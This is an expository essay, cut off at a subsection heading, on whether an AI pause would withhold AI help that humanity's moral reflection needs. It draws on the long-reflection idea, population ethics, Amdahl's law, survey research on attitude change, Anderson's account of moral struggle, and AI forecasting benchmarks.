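# Whether pausing AI gives up the AI help that moral reflection needs

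## The argument and its terms

A pause on AI is a deliberate halt, temporary or indefinite, to the development of more capable AI systems. Many people who call for one fear accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Some also argue that humanity should have time to think about its values and its future before it builds machines that could settle both. Essays and forum exchanges, most of them from 2025 and 2026, contain parts of an objection to this last argument. The objection is that thinking about values is intellectual work that advanced AI could help with, so a pause holds back some of the help that the thinking needs.

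Suppose only two countries have companies able to train the strongest models, and their governments sign a treaty banning the training of stronger ones for ten years. Existing models stay in use. The governments say people should have a decade to decide what future they want and how much of it they are willing to leave to machines. A critic replies that the treaty blocks what would have been the best thinking aid yet. She says that in ten years people will get about as far as they could have in a few months with the systems the treaty forbids. Both she and the governments want better moral judgement before the big decisions, but they disagree about how to get it.

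### Moral reflection and the long reflection

Moral reflection is thinking, alone or with others, that aims to improve one's view of what is valuable or right. Examples include a person revising their view of what people owe to animals after reading about factory farming, and a citizens' assembly spending six weekends on assisted dying. This definition does not require moral questions to have objective answers, because a person who doubts that they do can still ask what they would care about if they knew more and had thought longer.

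The long reflection is philosophers' term for giving a whole civilisation time to do this. Toby Ord set it out in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In his strategy, humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of an irreversible catastrophe is low and stays low. It then takes time to work out which possible future would be best, and only afterwards tries to bring it about. William MacAskill, another philosopher, had described the idea in interviews before the book came out, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the passages. In one, he imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value; in another, the period is perhaps a million years. Even these periods could be a small part of civilisation's lifetime. If it lasted a billion years, 10,000 years would be equivalent to about seven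 hours of an eighty-year life.

The case for waiting rests on the fact that careful people have been badly wrong about morality. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery was justified. A civilisation that settled other star systems while holding Aristotle's views might have taken slavery with it, and nobody has a good reason to think the present generation is the first without errors that serious.

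MacAskill assumed that people would reflect with the help of far greater intelligence and technological power than exist today, including AI systems that do moral philosophy, put arguments to people and perhaps devise new experiences for them to learn from. Humans would still make the judgements about right and wrong, at least until a slow and gradual transfer. This is AI assistance, in which AI informs, questions or organises human thinking and humans draw the conclusions. MacAskill contrasted it with a handoff, in which people leave the moral decisions to AI systems. He thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off options that humanity should keep open.

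A pause today would come much earlier than the period Ord and MacAskill had in mind, before humanity has either the security or the technology. Elmore and De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, still connect the two, quoting Ord's book and arguing that AI calls for such a period of reflection. They worry about a future in which AI does what people want and people defer to it on laws, planning and eventually everything important, until humans live like a domesticated species. They suggest that during a pause, societies could decide which domains to keep in human hands, compare the likely outcomes of building superintelligence with those of never building it, and seek broad consent, for example through a global referendum. The treaty in the example would keep that choice open and also provide ten years for thinking about it, and the critic's complaint is about those ten years.

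### The four premises

Nobody seems to have published the critic's argument in full. The version below is a reconstruction from its scattered parts.

1. How good the long-run future will be depends on moral questions that people have not yet settled.
2. More advanced AI would make settling them much faster, or would lead to better answers.
3. A pause withholds that help.
4. The time that a pause gains does not make up for the help that it withholds.

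Conclusion: a pause slows the very reflection that its supporters hope to get from it.

Premise 2 can be given a very large number. The essay *For A Deep Reflection*, which defends a version of Ord's proposal, suggests that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in 1,000. If "a few" means five, each year with such help does the work of 200 years without it, and the treaty's decade of human thought would take less than three weeks. The figure is a guess about systems that do not exist yet, with no measurement behind it, but it explains why the critic regards the loss as enormous.

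Someone could accept that AI help is valuable and that a pause withholds it, but still reject premise 4, because ten years of slow reflection before an irreversible decision may be worth more than a faster method that nobody has time to use. The critic also need not oppose every pause. The researcher Tom Davidson, for instance, would prefer a later one, when AI can help more.

The conclusion also concerns only moral reflection, so it isn't a general case against pausing. A commenter on Elmore and De Simone's post objects that delay prolongs disease, ageing and poverty for people now alive. If so, that harm counts against a pause regardless of the pause's effect on moral reflection, and people can weigh it separately.

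### Why a good future might be a narrow target

Hardly anyone thinks that moral inquiry is finished, so a weak form of premise 1 is easy to accept. The argument needs a stronger form, on which a wrong answer could lose us a large share of the value the future might have. The fullest case for this comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have had.

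In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay of the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) rate futures on a scale where extinction scores 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A near-best future scores at least 0.9 and a mostly-great one at least 0.5. The scores are defined by gambles, so a future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. They claim that few of the futures open to humanity would reach even 0.5 unless people make a serious effort to aim at the best outcomes.

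Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, shows how much could depend on one moral question. Suppose a civilisation can use the same resources to support either ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each or a hundred trillion people with 2 units each (the figures are invented). The total view adds up all the wellbeing, which gives 1 trillion units for the small world and 200 trillion for the large one. On this view, a civilisation that chose the small world would get only 0.5 per cent of the value it could have had. A critical-level view counts only the wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it. With the threshold at 5, the small world scores 950 billion and the large world minus 300 trillion, so the better option on the total view is far worse than an empty universe on this one. Variable-value views, which combine total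 and average wellbeing, may also rank the small world higher.

The example is troubling because nobody in the small world would have grounds for complaint. Its people live very well, and people who never come to exist can't protest or vote. If the total view is right, elections, markets and social movements, which correct many other mistakes, would not correct this one, and only moral argument could reveal it. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise other questions of the same kind: whether wellbeing consists in pleasant experience, in getting what one wants or in goods such as knowledge and friendship; what people would owe to digital minds; and who should get the resources of other star systems.

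Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a toy model of how such errors combine, in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. A civilisation can do well on four factors and still lose nearly all the value because of the fifth. The model illustrates the claim but does little to prove it, since the result follows from the decision to multiply. If the factors are added instead, one bad score lowers the total by at most a fifth of its maximum.

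Many people will feel that this is too demanding and that most decent futures are good enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this attitude "easygoing liberalism" and illustrate it fairly, with a future in which a hundred billion people are all very happy and free to live as they like, war is gone, nature is restored, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. People with this attitude would see no reason to call that future a failure.

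Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that it is surprisingly hard to state a moral theory on which such a world comes close to the best. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a flourishing Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the possible value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value instead has an upper limit that applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's share is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference that humanity makes, a great future may be easier to reach, but much depends on how the theory weighs bad things. If the theory totals goods and bads separately, each with its own limit, even a tiny proportion of bad things can spoil the result. That leaves a narrow family of theories that subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill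 find these implausible for other reasons.

The reply is strong against someone who already wants a theory of this kind, but weaker against someone who does not accept the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, since it implies that one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. A reader who finds that hope perverse has some reason to think those wonderful futures score higher than they allow. Moorhouse later gave some ground during a week that the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, devoted to the series in April 2026 (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he wrote that easygoing views are not "totally doomed", and that a future which scores close to zero could still hold far more joy and freedom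 than the world has ever had.

Premise 1 survives this in a moderate form. One participant in the thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but preferred to think of society as a ship that should keep moving towards better waters, whether or not it ever reaches the island. Even on that view, people need to know which waters are better, and the two populations above show that they do not yet know. The premise holds only that the answers matter, not that people would find them or act on them. According to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt both, even with superintelligent help, because people start from different convictions, trust different ways of reflecting, and may not want to follow an open-ended inquiry where it leads.

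Many supporters of a pause accept premise 1, and some rely on it. Elmore and De Simone hold that solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is necessary but not sufficient for going ahead with superintelligence. The essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* lists moral error among the dangers that would remain after alignment, along with AI-enabled coups and permanent mass unemployment. A participant in the discussion thread was surprised that anyone as pessimistic as MacAskill about the quality of the future did not want to pause immediately. Their disagreement with the critic is therefore about the other three premises.

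### Survival and flourishing

How much the argument matters depends on what one wants a pause to achieve. MacAskill separates two quantities, surviving and flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids losing almost all of the future's value this century, whether through extinction or a permanent loss of control. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Their product is the overall expected value of the future.

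MacAskill's illustration puts the chance of survival at 80 per cent and flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, at 10 per cent of the best feasible future. He says this is close to his own view. Making survival certain would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible future's value (20 per cent times 10 per cent). Making the future as good as possible, given survival, would add 72 per cent (80 per cent times 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much. These figures are one philosopher's guesses, and the ratio depends heavily on them. If survival were 99 per cent and flourishing 1 per cent, it would be 9,801. MacAskill also concedes that nobody knows how easily anyone could improve flourishing, so he claims only that it deserves about the same priority as survival.

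Suppose that the ten-year treaty raises the chance of survival from 80 to 85 per cent. Somebody who judges a pause by survival alone can grant the critic all four premises and still sign, because they would accept slower moral reflection for a better chance of survival. (They would have to think again only if poor reflection itself led to a catastrophe, say through a rash decision when the pause ends.) For somebody who also counts flourishing, the treaty raises the expected value of the future from 8 per cent to 8.5 if flourishing stays at 10 per cent. That gain disappears if losing AI help lowers flourishing to 9.4 per cent, and doubles if ten years of unhurried thought raise it to 10.6.

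## What moral reflection involves and what limits its speed

The critic says that the treaty's ten years of reflection would fit into a few months with better AI. Whether that could be true depends on what people do when they reflect. Some reflection is limited only by how much thinking gets done, and AI systems can do almost any amount of thinking. The rest requires people to meet, live under a new rule or get used to an idea, and faster AI speeds that up much less.

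### The parts of reflection

A citizens' assembly on assisted dying does most of what moral reflection can involve. Its members need facts and forecasts, such as how many patients would ask for help to die and whether relatives would pressure them. Searching the records of places that already allow assisted dying is thinking labour that would take a research staff months, and an AI system could do it in an afternoon. Where there are no records, somebody has to interview doctors and families, or wait to see which forecast comes true.

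Producing arguments and looking for their weak points consists almost entirely of thinking, so AI systems can multiply this work if they are any good at it, which many philosophers doubt. The same is largely true of checking whether a person's views are consistent. A member might believe that a doctor may switch off a ventilator when the patient asks, that a doctor may never cause a patient's death, and that switching off the ventilator causes the death. A machine can find the contradiction in seconds, but the member still has to decide which of the three beliefs to give up, which may take her anywhere from an evening to several years.

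AI could speed up only part of the work of understanding other people's views. It could interview thousands of people at once and summarize their worries, but each interview would still take an hour, and the members would still have to take in what people said. A member who wants to know why some disabled people fear the law will probably learn more from an afternoon with one of them than from a summary.

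The speed of conversation limits how fast a group can discuss and decide. If a hundred members each speak for five minutes on one question, the group needs more than eight hours to hear them all. Software can save much of that time by collecting and grouping written comments. It saves less of the time people need to bargain, or to come to trust a group that includes their opponents.

After an assisted dying law passes, parliament has to wait five years to see its five-year results. AI can help choose what to measure and notice trouble early, and several regions can try different rules at once, but a widow's view of the law ten years after her husband's death still takes ten years to form. The slowest step is usually the spread of a new view through a population, because most people are busy with other things.

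The share of moral reflection that consists of waiting and learning from experience varies a great deal from one question to another. It is large for assisted dying, but there is hardly any for the question of how many people there should be in the far future, because nobody can try out the answers.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers meet the same difficulty when they add processors to a machine. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, pointed out in the 1960s that the part of a job which extra processors cannot speed up limits the gain on the whole job. Let p be the share of the work that AI can speed up, measured by the time it takes people without help, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that share. If the whole job takes one unit of time unaided, the human part still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s. The speed-up factor S, the number of years of unaided reflection that people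 get through in one calendar year with AI help, is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a piece of reflection that would last ten years without AI, and suppose that AI does half of it ten times as fast. The human half takes five years, the other half takes six months, and the speed-up factor is about 1.8. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work, the job takes 1.9 years and the factor is about 5.3. Making the AI faster still helps less than one might expect:

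| Share that AI can speed up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI unlimited in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Nobody seems to have measured p for moral reflection, but the formula shows how large it would have to be for the critic's claims to hold. Fitting ten years of reflection into four months requires a 30-fold speedup, so no more than about 3 per cent of the work can run at human speed. *For A Deep Reflection* guesses at a much larger speedup, if it means that five years with AI could replace 1,000 without it. Even with infinitely fast AI, all the meeting, waiting and getting used to things in those 1,000 years would then have to add up to five years or less.

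The law assumes that the amount of work is fixed and that its parts follow one another. In moral reflection, the parts can overlap, since people can live under a new law while philosophers argue about it. The human part can also shrink, because good forecasts might spare a country two failed reforms before it finds one that works. But AI can also add to the human part. Someone who reads a book a week gets through 520 books in the treaty's decade, and if an AI system wrote a thousand good books on population ethics, she would have to decide which ones to skip. She could ask the AI to choose and summarise, but the more of the weighing she leaves to it, the closer she comes to a handoff.

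### Philosophy without a laboratory

The critic can answer that p is close to 1 for the questions in premise 1, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Chemists have to wait for reactions, and medical researchers have to wait for patients to recover or die, so AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait for those results. On this view, AI could speed up philosophy more than laboratory science.

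An argument about population size, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s, shows what she has in mind. It starts with ten billion people who have 100 units of wellbeing each. Ten billion more are then added, with 20 units each. Their lives are worth living and they take nothing from the others, so adding them doesn't seem to make the world worse. Next, everyone is brought to 70. This looks like an improvement, because the total rises from 1,200 billion to 1,400 billion, the average rises from 60 to 70, and the inequality disappears. A world of twenty billion people at 70 therefore seems no worse than the original. If the two steps are repeated often enough, a hundred trillion people with 2 units each also seem no worse than the original ten billion. Most people reject that conclusion, so they have to give up one of the steps.

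Finding this out took no experiment, and a tireless reasoner could keep looking for more such problems and for ways to solve them. This is a good reason to think p is higher for population ethics than for assisted dying.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, distrusts moral intuitions about imagined cases. In a 2018 podcast interview, the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she describes them as simulated deliberation, in which we picture what would happen if we acted in some way and notice how we respond. Even real deliberation often fails, she says, since people think hard about a decision, make it and then regret it. Deliberation about cases that nobody expects to face should be even less reliable. Her example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about abortion, in which human beings grow from seeds that drift through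 the window and take root in the carpet. If people reproduced like that, Anderson says, society would be so different that we have no idea which moral rules would make sense.

A world of a hundred trillion people is about as far from anyone's experience as the carpet seeds are. Her objection is therefore a reason not to trust a verdict on such a world, and more AI labour would not make the verdict more trustworthy. Her objection does less to undermine the finding that the steps and the verdict conflict, because they conflict whether or not we trust them. So AI may be able to map the conflicts in population ethics very fast and still leave people unsure what to do about them.

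### How people come to change their views

The critic also doesn't consider how many of the people who are supposed to reflect would change their views, or how soon, if an AI system found an excellent argument tomorrow.

The clearest experiment on whether ethical argument changes behaviour comes from a philosophy course. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019), presenting their first results at a conference, noted that earlier work had suggested it has little influence. For the published version, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Everyone read a philosophy article on their topic, could watch a related video and then joined a 50-minute group discussion led by a teaching assistant. The researchers looked at students' real choices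 outside the laboratory as well as what they said.

The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, reported the figures from the conference version. Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of meal-plan spending that went to meat fell from 52 per cent to 45 per cent and did not rise again in the two months of data. This is a surprisingly large effect for one article and about an hour of class. If argument produced it, the critic has some support, because AI could give a good argument to everyone with a phone.

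The researchers disagree about what caused the effect. Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel ranks social influence first, the video second and rational argument last. Classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned that they were vegetarians, which made it look normal or achievable. Cokelet and Singer think that reason may have done more. The psychologist Nina Strohminger, who would like the effect to be real, could not rule out some hidden difference between the groups and suspected that another nudge might undo the effect. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, describes a follow-up in which 730 students read and discussed the case for vegetarianism and half of them also watched a video with factory-farm footage. This design can separate the effect of the footage from that of the rest of the lesson, but it can't separate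 the effect of the argument from that of the classmates. The second distinction matters more for the critic, because AI can supply arguments more easily than it can supply a friend who has stopped eating meat.

Outside the classroom, lasting change looks rare. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used a survey that put the same questions to the same American adults three times over four years, with interviews between 2006 and 2014. They wanted to tell a real change of mind from a bad day or a misread question. If a woman changes her answer between the first and second interviews because she has changed her mind, her second answer is the best guide to her third. If she merely wobbled, her first answer is just as good a guide. In their model

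predicted third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

where α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ measures how much more the second answer tells us than the first. A φ of 0.5 means that people drift back to where they were, and a φ near 1 means that changes last.

For most of the 183 items, φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. When asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 respondents changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes were temporary fluctuations, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, and 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the items, and no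 item showed lasting change in more than 5 per cent of the sample. Young people's views on whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die did shift, but there was no evidence of lasting change among people over 30.

Kiley and Vaisey conclude that much cultural change comes from older people dying and younger ones taking their place. This would greatly limit how far views could shift in ten years. If adults' ages were spread evenly from 18 to 78, a sixth of adults would be replaced in that time. Even if everyone who died had held the old view and every newcomer held the new one, support for the new view would rise by only 17 percentage points.

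But there are exceptions that matter for the treaty. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, in a period when leading politicians were changing sides and the issue was widely discussed. Opinion on legalising marijuana was also shifting in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. Their method also misses some change by design, because random errors in people's answers lower the estimate of φ, and the constant α absorbs any movement the whole population makes in one direction.

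Other researchers find more change in people's views. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) cites growing evidence from longer-running surveys that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) compared 609 items from seven surveys in five countries and found that change within a person is common but usually small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree, which gives some reason to doubt that information alone makes people more likely to change their views.

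All these surveys describe ordinary life, in which hardly anyone sets aside time to rethink their values. If a society spent ten years debating its future, opinion might shift as it did on gay rights rather than barely move as it did on abortion. Pause supporters need something like this to happen, because a decade in which adults hardly change their minds would be of little use to them with or without AI.

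### Moral change through struggle

Anderson goes further and holds that people learn moral truths partly through conflict, so struggle helps them find the answer as well as spread it. Her main case is the abolition of slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a blog post on one of her lectures, retells her example of John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace". He was deeply religious while he traded in human beings, and the trade gave him no qualms. He came to look back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously.

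She attributes such blindness to bias. In the podcast she says that people who gain from an arrangement tend to think it acceptable to everyone, and that argument alone seldom changes their minds. Even opponents of slavery could reason badly when they relied on thought alone. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, because denying them was an injustice, but thought that most enslaved people should wait decades for their freedom. In her view, contention corrects such bias. The term covers the ways people refuse to go along with the rules they live under, from petitions and boycotts to running away. American slaveholders wrote volumes to prove that slaves were happier than free workers in the North, but slaves kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south to become slaves.

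In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) adds what she calls experiments in living, in which people try out a new set of moral rules and see whether those affected can live with them, as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to do after emancipation. She argues that biases are more likely to be noticed when everyone affected can help design and judge the experiment.

The British campaign against slavery fits this picture fairly well. The historian Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces its start in the late 1780s to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. HistPhil (2023), a blog on the history of philanthropy, describes the many pamphlets, poems and sermons that followed, along with petitions from local societies across the country and a boycott of slave-grown sugar that crossed religious and social lines. A conservative backlash against the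 French Revolution then stopped the movement for a time. Campaigners at home and the resistance of enslaved people overseas revived it, and Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. With AI the abolitionists could have written their pamphlets in a day, but it is much harder to see how AI would have shortened the backlash or replaced the households that gave up sugar.

How far this counts against the critic depends on what one thinks morality is. Anderson thinks right and wrong consist in principles that everyone could accept together, which would make mass refusal direct evidence that a rule is wrong. Someone who thinks slavery would have been wrong even if everybody had accepted it can say that Condorcet had already found the main truth, and that the struggle only made others act on it. On that view, people could still find the answer quickly, though it would spread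 slowly.

Her account also has trouble with those who can't take part in a struggle, such as animals and future people. Animal-welfare laws exist even though animals can't petition or boycott, so argument on behalf of others must sometimes work. Several of the questions in premise 1 are about people who may never exist. Social movements can also be reactionary, as the Bath post points out, so winning does not show that a movement was right. Her evidence is most persuasive on how living people treat one another, because the people burdened by a rule know things about it that nobody else does.

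### The basin of good reflective governance

In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asks how AI could help humanity enter what he calls the basin of good reflective governance. A ball dropped anywhere inside a basin rolls to the same place. Similarly, a society inside this basin may hold many false moral views, but its ways of arguing, deciding and changing course keep correcting them, and it eventually reaches an outcome that people today would be glad of. On this view, the task is to enter the basin, and the details of the final answer to the moral questions can wait.

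This makes the job smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that settling the great moral questions would take unaided humanity 1,000 years and building good enough institutions would take thirty. Without AI help, the treaty's decade would end twenty years before the institutions were finished. Finishing them in time would require working three times as fast overall, which AI could achieve by doing about three-quarters of the work ten times as fast as people. That share may be optimistic, because building institutions consists largely of people deciding together and living with the results, which are the parts AI speeds up least.

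Cotton-Barratt thinks AI could help, for example by negotiating on people's behalf or by acting as a witness that all sides can trust. He prefers routes that make many people wiser and better at cooperating to routes that put one intelligence in charge, and he would rather have 100,000 people coordinate on a solution than 100. People might still choose a handoff later, but they would do so deliberately, from inside the basin, with good ways of reflecting already in place.

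Cotton-Barratt presents these ideas as old and imperfect, and much of the argument assumes that self-correcting societies would eventually reach the same moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill question whether reflection would bring people to the same answers. If they are right to doubt it, two societies could both correct themselves for centuries and still end up with very different views, each sure that it had improved. It is also unclear how anyone would know that a society had become self-correcting. Cotton-Barratt thinks humanity has not yet become so, at least not robustly. The British Parliament abolished slavery in 1833 after upholding it for generations under much the same constitution, and an observer in 1780 would have had little reason to call that constitution self-correcting.

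## AI tools for forecasting, argument mapping and deliberation

The critic's second premise is about future systems, but the only evidence for it comes from tools people can already use. Three kinds of tool do work that the citizens' assembly on assisted dying would otherwise do by itself. Forecasting systems estimate what would happen under a new law, argument-mapping tools lay out the reasons for and against it, and deliberation tools help the members understand one another and agree on a text. Public scoreboards rank forecasting systems, but some of the tools designed for moral disagreement have never been tested in a trial.

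### Forecasting

A forecasting system is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. Someone first writes a question with a checkable answer, such as "Will assisted deaths exceed 3 per cent of all deaths in 2031, according to the national statistics office?" rather than "Will assisted dying get out of hand?" The program splits the question into smaller ones, such as what happened elsewhere in the fifth year after a similar law, and turns these into searches. It fetches recent documents, removes the stale and irrelevant ones, and gives the rest to several models, each of which estimates a probability. Another model compares their reasoning and produces the final number. The startup Cassi AI's system works roughly like this, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*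 (July 2026).

Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. Before giving a probability, a bot has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time.

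In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries a forecasting system built by the company FutureSearch. To judge whether a new philanthropic project against the common cold would succeed, he asked how likely it was that colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7 per cent. One of its reasons was that the country does not routinely count colds, so a halving would be hard to demonstrate. That is useful for a philanthropist to know, even one who doubts the estimate.

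The usual way to mark such answers is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80 per cent:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25. The score discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that an event is 80 per cent likely can expect 0.16 if she says so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), but a worse 0.20 if she claims to be certain. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, adjusts the score for question difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, ForecastBench then reports the result on a scale where 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is an uninformed guess.

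ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions come from prediction platforms and concern events such as elections, and a program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts. In July the institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions, which no AI system had done before. These results don't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. They show only that any difference is too small to detect with this data. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one between them would appear by chance about 41 per cent of the time. The institute last collected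 superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions, and it admits that this method gets less reliable each year.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally argue in teams and keep revising. Some of the supposedly harder questions were about matters such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. An older model's forecasts also correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests that it was mostly copying them. A pseudonymous forum writer, Dominus (2026), calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten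 the market price they were given. That includes the superforecasters' median, so the complaint applies to the humans too. A tool that relies on market prices would be least useful for moral reflection, because there are no betting markets on questions such as how widows will feel about an assisted dying law ten years later.

Good Judgment also cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters beat the bots by a large margin until 2025. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions, without letting the bots see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the next round and the earlier scores. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

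| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, but individual professionals still do well. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots also vary widely in quality. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots from the summer tournament, the team scored −12.08, so a person who picks an AI forecaster at random shouldn't expect it to perform as well as the ten best bots.

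Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. For questions of that length, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as skilled people. They are also far cheaper and faster. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

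The speed of AI forecasting tools helps the critic's case most. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. If his week has 40 working hours, the model is 80 times as fast, so s in Amdahl's formula would be 80 for this part of the work. He also finds that the systems sometimes misapply probability, rely too much on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

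#### Why short-term skill may not carry over

Unlike the tournament questions, the assembly's questions are conditional, because its members want to know what would happen *if* the country passed the law. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

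Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Countries that legalise assisted dying may be ones where people already trust their doctors. A forecaster who expects little pressure on patients wherever such a law passes could be right, yet the law could still be unsafe in a country without that trust. The assembly needs a causal forecast, which compares the same country with and without the law, but nobody can observe both. The institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, so they can check causal forecasts directly. A game is much simpler than a country, but it may show how much skill AI systems lose when they move from ordinary forecasts to causal ones.

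Forecasting the far future is harder still. Tournament forecasters get hundreds of results a year and can correct their habits, whereas someone forecasting the year 2126 will not live to see the result. The habits that win tournaments may also be wrong for long-range forecasts. Giving extra weight to the status quo works over three months because most things stay as they are, but hardly anything does over three centuries. People can still ask the software such questions. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, describes a session with Metaculus's new Autocast tool that included a question about the chance of AI killing 80 per cent of humanity by 2100.

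Forecasters may also be weak at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. The blog counts this forecast among their failures. Some experts think these misses are one long run of bad luck, since AI's abilities tend to rise together, and expect forecasters to do better later. Others suspect that starting from historical averages doesn't work for AI. People deciding at the end of the treaty's ten years whether to build superintelligence would want a long-range, conditional forecast about AI, so all of these weaknesses would apply at once.

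Evans's *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes training models only on text up to a certain date, which could be 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. Researchers could then test long-range forecasts without waiting a century, by asking a model that knows nothing after 1900 about the twentieth century and marking its answers the same day. But far less text survives from 1900 than from today, so such a model would probably reason less well than current ones.

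#### What forecasts can do for moral questions

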